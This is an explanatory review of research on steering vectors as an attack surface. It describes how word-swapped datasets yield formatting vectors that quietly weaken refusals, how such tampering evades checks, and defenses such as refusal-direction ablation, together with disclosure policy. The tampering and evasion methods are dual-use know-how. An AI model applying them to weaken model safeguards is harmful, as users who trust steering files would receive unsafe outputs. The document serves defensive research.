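Yes, researchers have made steering vectors that have the harmless effect advertised but also weaken a model's refusals. These vectors can pass several checks that a careful user might run, but a short test with harmful requests would probably expose them.

The people at risk are those who download steering files and trust them. People already share such files. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model-hosting site Hugging Face offers ready-made vectors for several popular models, and that llama.cpp, a program for running open-weight models, can load them.

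### A formatting aid that weakens refusal

Aidakhmetov and colleagues consider a malicious distributor who offers a bundle containing example texts, a vector computed from them, a recommended strength, and a certificate that lets users confirm the vector came from those texts.

They tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four advertised effects: replies in Spanish, in French, in lowercase and with bold text. For each of the eight combinations of model and effect, they started with 20 pairs of texts, one asking for the effect and the other not. They computed a clean difference-in-means vector from these texts, then changed 4–6% of the tokens and computed a new vector. Most changes swapped a word for a near-synonym, such as "concise" for "short", and none altered the instruction asking for the advertised effect.

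The team tried each vector on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Three language models judged the replies to harmful requests by majority vote, and they counted incoherent replies as safe.

With the tampered vectors, between 20% and 55% of harmful requests succeeded, which was 19 to 51 points more than with the clean vectors. The largest rise, from 4% to 55%, was for the lowercase vector on Llama. The share of harmless replies that showed the advertised effect changed by at most 11 points, and the largest changes were increases. A user might have become suspicious of the lowercase vector on Gemma anyway, because even the clean version produced lowercase replies only 14% of the time.

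The earlier two-dimensional example shows how one vector can both change writing style and suppress refusal. Refusal lies along (0, 1), and the averages are (1, 4) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Suppose the first coordinate now controls lowercase writing. A clean vector of (4, 0) moves the harmful average to (5, 4), which changes the style without affecting refusal. A tampered vector of (4, −3) moves it to (5, 1), where the refusal coordinate is as low as for a harmless request. The tampered vector also moves the harmless average to (5, −2), but the model would have answered those requests anyway, so a user who tests only harmless requests sees only the change to lowercase.

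In this example, the tampered vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with (0, −1), the direction that suppresses refusal. The real tampered vectors had average similarities of 0.22 to 0.59, while those of the clean vectors were within 0.10 of zero.

### Why honest arithmetic is not enough

If a distributor tampers with the texts and then correctly computes the vector from them, a user who recomputes the vector from the supplied texts will get an exact match. The match rules out the possibility that the distributor substituted an unrelated vector, but it cannot reveal the tampering with the texts.

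If the texts came from a well-known public collection, comparing them with the original would reveal the changes immediately. But a distributor who wrote the texts can publish only the tampered version, so there is no public original to compare it with.

Reading the texts rarely reveals tampering either. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag any text that seemed harmful or tampered with. It flagged all 128 harmful prompts in a control set and none of the 448 harmless or unaltered texts, but only 17 of the 960 tampered ones. Eleven of those 17 came from a single prompt about explaining a refrigerator to a 10-year-old, in which the tampering had replaced "refrigerator" with words such as "bartender".

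A stricter user could reject a whole dataset after one flag. The 960 texts made up 24 datasets, so the 17 flags would have led that user to reject at most 17 of them. A distributor could also run the same screen first and replace any flagged texts.

Statistical methods that discount unusual examples work better against cruder tampering. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted whole examples in datasets for six behaviors. Steering mostly still worked until 10–20% of the examples were corrupt. Beyond that, corrupt examples showing a second behavior could add that behavior to the vector, sometimes without much effect on the first.

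The team then replaced the ordinary average with a robust one, which gives less weight to examples far from the center. This removed most of the damage in many cases, but it was less reliable when the two behaviors had similar directions. It would probably do little against the word swaps, because a robust average can identify outliers only when most of the examples are intact, and the swaps made small changes to more than half of the texts in a dataset.

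### Removing the refusal component

The repair that Aidakhmetov and colleagues propose is to ablate the refusal direction from the steering vector before using it:

$$v' = v - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}v.$$

The tampered vector (4, −3) has a component of −3 along (0, 1). Subtracting −3 × (0, 1) gives (4, 0), the clean vector. This edit changes only the steering vector the user adds, so the model's own activations keep their refusal component.

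In the experiments, the repair closed an average of 82% of the gap between the tampered and clean vectors. For example, if harmful requests succeeded 45% of the time with a tampered vector and 5% with a clean one, closing 82% of the gap would lower the rate to about 12%. The advertised effect changed by at most 9 points. The repair made little difference to clean vectors, so a user could apply it without knowing whether a file was tampered with.

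The test favored the defender in one respect, because the repair removed the same estimate of the refusal direction that the attack had targeted, whereas a real user would have to make their own estimate. Suppose the user's estimate in the example were (0.28, 0.96), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the true direction. The repair would then give about (4.5, −1.3), leaving 44% of the weakening. This is a bad case, because the whole error lies along the lowercase direction. If the error were at right angles to both the lowercase and refusal directions, only about 8% would remain.

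A user can also reject any vector whose cosine similarity to the refusal-suppressing direction exceeds a limit. The team tested this on the combination with the largest rise, using an attacker who knew the limit and stayed within it. With a limit of 0.10, 5.7% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector. With a looser limit of 0.30, 8.3% succeeded. These results are encouraging, but they cover one combination on one model, and the attacker targeted only one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal, and a vector aimed at another of them might pass this check.

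### Honest vectors can weaken refusal too

Like the JSON vector described earlier, other vectors made without malicious intent can weaken refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering usually changed the success rate of plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. When simple jailbreaks were added, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50. A vector's name did not reliably indicate its effect on safety. For example, a vector that encouraged the model to coordinate with other AIs made it harder to jailbreak.

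The angle between the vector and the refusal direction was a better predictor. On five of the six models, it explained at least 85% of the variation in how different vectors affected one type of jailbreak. Yet removing the refusal component from the vectors reduced the average change in attack success by only 15–25% on those models.

That is far less than the 82% recovered from tampered vectors, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the lower one also counts vectors that strengthened refusal. It still makes sense that less is recovered from honest vectors. The tampering added a component along one known direction, so removing that direction removes most of the damage. An honest vector may overlap with other directions involved in refusal, and later layers may turn what remains into a change in refusal.

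In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026), Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models and found a similar problem with vectors meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. One method finds a direction for mistaken refusals, removes what it shares with the direction for justified refusals, and ablates the rest. This resembles the repair for tampered vectors. The table gives the model's safety score with that method, where 1 means that an automatic judge found no harmful replies.

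| Model | Plain harmful requests, before and after steering | Same kind of requests with jailbreaks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.55, 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88, 0.93 | 0.60, 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.92, 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92, 0.96 | 0.60, 0.50 |

Steering made all four models less resistant to jailbreaks, even though three of them appeared slightly safer when tested with plain harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé suggest that a jailbreak makes the model's activations for a harmful request look more like those for a harmless one, so steering that encourages answers to harmless requests also affects the disguised request.

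The JSON vector also made jailbreaks more effective. An automated jailbreak that Xiong and colleagues ran against Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 77% of the time without steering and about 89% with the vector.

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, propose a different way to clean a vector. They found that ablating the refusal direction did not fully restore safety on Qwen2.5-7B and weakened the intended effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Their method instead searches for a new vector $v$, of the same length as the original $v_0$, that minimizes

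$$\|z_v(x) - z_{v_0}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z_v(y) - z_0(y)\|^2.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt where the user wants the steering to work, $y$ is a harmful prompt, and $z$ is the activation at a later layer with the vector in the subscript added ($z_0$ means no steering). The first term keeps the intended effect, and the second makes the model process harmful prompts as it would without steering. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

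One of Aravindan and colleagues' vectors, meant to make Qwen more willing to accept correction, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 28.7% to 45.0%. The replacement vectors brought success rates back to roughly the unsteered level while keeping the intended effect. However, they measured safety only with plain harmful requests, a test that missed the damage in the table above. A user would also have to repeat the search for every new vector.

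### What should a user check?

The most useful check, which takes little effort, is to send the model some harmful requests with the steering off, then send the same requests with it on at the recommended strength. With the weakest tampered vectors in the study by Aidakhmetov and colleagues, about 20% of harmful requests succeeded. At that rate, a user who tried 20 similar requests would have about a 1% chance ($0.8^{20}$) of seeing none succeed.

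Testing resistance to jailbreaks takes more work, because many jailbreaks succeed even without steering. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering lowered the safety score from 0.60 to 0.48. If those scores are shares of safe replies, a user would need about 270 jailbreak attempts with steering and 270 without for an 80% chance of detecting such a drop. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on change.

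A steering matrix needs broader tests than a vector. Someone could alter the matrix so that it misbehaves on only one subject, and tests that don't cover that subject would miss the change. If a matrix was built with AlphaSteer's published formula, a user can at least check that it has rank one and pushes along a refusal direction. Those checks don't show whether the matrix correctly detects harmful input.

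Refusal tests also miss other kinds of harm. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, built a steering plugin that promotes a brand while improving refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plugin raised the share of neutral consumer questions that led the model to mention Coca-Cola from 26.7% to 97.8%. It also raised refusals of harmful requests from 84% to 98%, so a user who tested only for safety would have had reason to prefer the malicious file.

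A steering file can be dangerous before any steering begins. Yan and colleagues audited eight steering libraries and found that four could run code hidden in a file when the user loaded it. A format that stores only numbers is safer. None of the eight libraries checked digital signatures or hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. Users can compare hashes themselves if the original publisher lists them somewhere trustworthy, but this doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

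Users who want a simple formatting effect may find it easier to compute their own vector than to download one. The tampered datasets contained only 20 pairs of texts each, so a user could write a similar set. They would still need to test whether the vector weakens the model's refusals.

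## What should be published, and when?

If a model is already public, researchers can usually publish a steering defense for it in full, because attackers gain little from the files and people need them to test the defense. The things most worth keeping secret are an original checkpoint that nobody outside the developer has seen, the positions of any decoys, and attack examples a company has collected from its own service.

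### The case for full disclosure

Inventors often overestimate their own defenses, and publication lets others correct them. The inventors of circuit breakers released their code and defended checkpoints. Schwinn and Geisler ran their attack in that code with the same scoring script, so readers could see which changes had raised the attack's success rate to 100%. They thanked the inventors for their help and for the release, which had "considerably reduced the effort" of an outside evaluation.

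Publishing less can make a result harder to interpret. Truong gives no settings for the AlphaSteer test, so readers can't tell whether the damage to Gemma came from AlphaSteer itself or from the version Truong tested. Anyone with the fitted matrices could investigate.

Exact files matter more to people checking a published result, who need the same vector the researchers used, than to attackers, who can often use a rough substitute. Young found that some edited models came out slightly different when rebuilt from the same stored settings on other hardware, and released the edited weights partly for that reason.

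A full account also shows where researchers departed from their own rules. Russinovich lists three points at which he used his own judgment in configuring CounterSteer. In one case, separate batches of examples for GLM-4.5-Air gave directions with a similarity of only 0.31 to 0.33, far below his reference point of 0.70, but he kept the direction because it passed his later tests. Someone planning to use CounterSteer on that model would want to know this.

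Supporters of disclosure also argue that secrecy creates a false sense of security. Schwinn and Geisler warn that when researchers overstate a defense, users may rely on protection they don't have. This argument is hard to dispute for private copies of a model, since the person running the model can turn the steering off. It is only partly right for hosted services. Attackers did better against MELON when they knew its details, so an operator might gain some protection by keeping such details private. But the operator would not know how much of the protection came from secrecy unless someone had also tested the defense with full knowledge of it. It is reasonable to add secrecy to a defense that has passed such a test, but secrecy is a poor replacement for testing.

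Arditi and colleagues faced a harder version of this question because they were publishing an attack. They acknowledged that it "marginally lowers the bar" for removing a model's safeguards. In defense of publishing, they noted that people already knew how to remove safeguards by fine-tuning, and that models at the time posed a relatively low risk of misuse. They expected the risk to grow, and wanted scientists to agree on the limits of current safety techniques so that policymakers and researchers could take them into account.

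This is a good argument for having published in 2024. It is weaker for a new attack on a model that could do serious harm, because the argument depends partly on the models being fairly harmless. Researchers therefore need to reconsider it as models improve.

### The case for restraint

A published refusal vector saves some work for people who lack the skill to produce their own, which is one argument for withholding such files. But these people are more likely to look for a finished model with its refusals already removed, and such models are easy to find. Other people had already published them for nine of the ten original models in Young's study. Making a new one is also quick, since Young's automated searches for direction-based edits took a median of 18 minutes on one data-center GPU for models with 22 to 32 billion parameters.

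The argument for withholding is stronger for finished models, because people can run them without understanding how they were made. It is strongest for the first edited copy of a particular model, which gives unskilled people something they could not get before, whereas a tenth copy changes little.

Another argument is that nobody can recall published weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a company can monitor or shut down a model it hosts, but can do neither with a downloaded copy. They accept that open weights have real benefits, including private local use, adaptation to neglected languages and independent auditing. They would allow open weights for less capable models and keep the most capable ones behind controlled access.

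Developers do lose control of a model when they release its weights. If a model is already public, its developer lost that control before anyone published a steering vector for it. The loss-of-control argument applies much more directly to releasing an original checkpoint that the developer has kept private.

Publishing any file is irreversible, while a withheld file can still be published later, which is a reason to pause when the risks are unclear. But during a delay, other people can't check the claims or use the defense. A delay is easier to justify if it has a purpose and an end date.

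The last argument is that research into how models work helps both attackers and defenders. Arditi and colleagues studied how models refuse and built their attack on the refusal direction they found. Defenders use the same direction to strengthen refusals and to clean tampered steering vectors. Derya and Sunar also used it to build a jailbreak detector, Representation Trajectory Verification, which measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. It flags prompts whose pattern differs from those of ordinary harmless and harmful requests. The best attack made with full knowledge of the detector succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing.

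Keeping the refusal direction secret is rarely practical, because finding it takes little more than averaging. A developer can instead try to disguise it with decoy directions inside the model, but these can also mislead defenders. Suppose a user checks whether a downloaded steering vector weakens refusal by estimating the refusal direction and measuring how far the vector points against it. On a model with decoys, the estimate would point mostly along a decoy, and the check could miss the tampering. No experiment has tested this, but it follows from how the decoys work. Detectors built on the refusal direction could have the same problem.

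### What researchers have released

Researchers follow no common rule. Russinovich releases CounterSteer's fitted directions, along with the layers and strengths he used on five models.

Derya and Sunar wrote that their code would be available after peer review. They gave no security reason for the delay, and their paper already describes the detector and their attack on JBShield. The delay mainly affects people who want to check the results, since they have to rebuild the detector from the description.

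Young produced 46 edited models and made 36 freely available. Young withheld the five based on Gemma-2-27B because Google's terms forbid attempts to get around that model's safety filters, and sharing them might have broken the license. The decision had nothing to do with how dangerous the models were, and other people had already published similar ones.

Five more, based on OLMo-2-32B, require users to log in and share their contact details. Young added this step because no public copy of that model with its refusals removed had been found. Approval is automatic, however, so the step records who downloads the models without stopping anyone. This was a weak precaution in the case where restraint mattered most, since these may have been the first such copies. Young did keep the models' responses to harmful prompts private and published only the automatic judges' labels for them.

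Truong advises developers to apply refusal aliases before a model's first release, and reports which layers and settings worked best on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Publishing these details does no harm, because the original versions of both models are already public. A developer who applied aliases to a new model would have a reason to keep the chosen layers and settings private.

None of these researchers cited security as a reason for withholding a defense's vector, matrix or thresholds. Those who withheld anything for safety withheld harmful content, such as the model responses in Young's study or the documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out of their training data.

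### What the European Union's code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. They may use other means instead, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Most researchers who publish steering defenses therefore fall outside it. The chapter is still a useful example because it gives different audiences different amounts of detail.

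- The public gets a summary with a high-level description of the safeguards, where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Companies may remove details that would undermine the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.
- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, gets a full report that describes every safeguard and its limitations. Companies may redact this report only if national security law requires it. They must also keep a more detailed description of the safeguards and provide it on request.
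- Independent evaluators get free access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless the company can show that the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Access can be through an online interface or the company's own hardware, so evaluators need not receive a copy.

If evaluators follow the chapter's conditions, a company also can't retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find. The company can delay publication for at most 30 business days, unless disclosure would significantly increase the risk.

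These rules cover the internals of a defense only as part of "safety mitigations". They don't specify whether the public summary should include steering vectors, thresholds or the examples used to fit them. A company could probably tell the public that it uses activation steering and give the details only to the AI Office.

The chapter is clearer about open weights, requiring safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, given how the company plans to release the model. Run-time steering alone would be unlikely to meet that standard for a downloadable model, because users can run the model without it.

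### What the American draft guidance recommends

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft of a voluntary guide for developers of models that could be seriously misused. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the draft and invited public comments until March 15, 2025.

The draft recommends that developers publish as much detail about their safeguards as they can "without rendering the safeguards ineffective". This recommendation covers defense internals in general terms but doesn't list particular kinds of file. The draft also recommends sharing more detail with other developers and companies that build on the model.

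Red teams, the people a developer asks to attack its own system, should know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would. The developer should also state what it did not tell them about the safeguards.

These two recommendations suggest a practical way to decide what to publish. A developer could give one group of testers everything and another group only what is already public. If the first group does no better, the extra details are probably safe to release, but if it does much better, the defense relies on secrecy. The comparison would need many more cases than Russinovich's experiment used.

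The draft also recommends that developers publish a policy for reporting flaws, offer rewards for finding them, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy in good faith. The draft counts weaknesses in safeguards as flaws, so someone who broke a steering defense could report the weakness under such a policy.

### Reporting a flaw when nobody can recall the model

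In ordinary software security, someone who finds a flaw often tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, calls for a similar system for AI, with better ways to pass reports to everyone affected, because many jailbreaks work on models from several companies. A workshop version of the paper proposes standard report forms, rewards for finding flaws, and coordination centers for flaws that affect many developers. The proposal has 34 authors from fields including machine learning, security and law, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025).

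The proposal covers reports of flaws, not what the inventors of a defense should publish, but it could still help with attacks on steering defenses. Attacks on the refusal direction work on many model families, so a report sent to one developer would not reach most of the affected companies.

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can fix the problem. A company that runs CounterSteer on its own servers could respond to a private report by refitting the direction or adding another safeguard. If the flaw is in a defended checkpoint that people have already downloaded, the developer can correct the next version but can't change existing copies. The U.S. draft tells developers assessing risk to consider how quickly they could address a flaw after it becomes public, but they may never be able to address one in downloaded weights.

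A delay can still be useful if it gives someone time to act. Companies that host the model can add filters, and a website that distributes a tampered steering file can remove it. Six weeks is probably enough for either. Waiting achieves nothing when the only people affected are running private copies of a public model.

Sharing a defense with outsiders is most useful before the weights are first released. The developer can then still fix any flaws the outsiders find, and the fix will reach everyone who downloads the model.

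### Three questions for each artifact

Authors deciding whether to publish part of a defense can ask whether an outsider could recompute it, whether an attacker needs it, and who else would benefit from it. The table applies these questions to five artifacts. Entries in the last column and those marked "judgment" elsewhere are judgments. The rest are based on published experiments or on how the defenses work.

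| Artifact | Can an outsider recompute it? | Does an attacker need it? | Who else gains from it? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal vector | Usually, from the public weights and a few hundred prompts | Rarely, though it may save work where the usual estimate fails | People who test defenses or check steering files | Publish |
| Steering matrix | Yes, if the fitting examples are public; otherwise probably only a rough substitute (judgment) | Not on a private copy; against a hosted service, a substitute may be enough (judgment) | Operators who want to use the defense, and outside testers | Publish, unless it depends on a few private examples |
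| Detector thresholds and fitting data | Thresholds roughly, with the method and similar examples (judgment); private examples, no | Unclear; they could help an attacker practice against a replica (judgment) | Testers measuring missed attacks and false alarms | Publish for research; a live service can show its own only to testers |
| Decoy placement | Partly, by searching for the altered neurons | No, but it would make an attack easier (judgment) | Auditors and users who need the real refusal direction | Publish the method, but give exact positions only to testers |
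| Original checkpoint | No, if the developer has never released it | No, but having it makes an attack on the defense unnecessary | Evaluators studying the model without its safeguards | Withhold it, and offer supervised access |

The first two rows are the easiest to decide. CounterSteer's full procedure for fitting and testing a new vector took one day on Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that secrecy would cause little delay. A steering matrix deserves more care only if a company fitted it to private examples.

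Whether to publish thresholds and fitting data is harder to judge. JBShield flags a prompt only when two scores both exceed their thresholds, and Derya and Sunar's attack kept one score low. The attack worked whether they fitted JBShield with 10 examples of each kind or as many as 50, so refitting the detector did not fix the weakness. But the attack used JBShield's own score as a guide, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do without access to the detector. Operators may also have other reasons for secrecy, since fitting data from a live service could include customers' messages and labeled conditions could reveal the operator's policies.

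The positions of the decoys are the closest thing to a secret key in any of these defenses. Muhamed and colleagues' attackers knew that the model contained decoys but had to look for them. Someone with a list of the altered neurons could switch them off and would probably lose little of the model's ability, since the method uses neurons that normally contribute little. But the positions make a poor key by Kerckhoffs's standard, because a developer can't change them in copies that people have already downloaded. Keeping them private can slow attackers down, but a developer should assume that someone will eventually find them. For a research model based on Llama 3, secrecy doesn't have even that small benefit, so the researchers might as well publish the positions.

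The original checkpoint is the only one of the five whose secrecy can be essential to the defense. The EU code appears to reflect this, since it requires companies to protect a model's weights from theft until the weights are public, and its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. A company that released only a defended checkpoint would therefore seem to still have to protect the original, unless a more capable model was already available to download.
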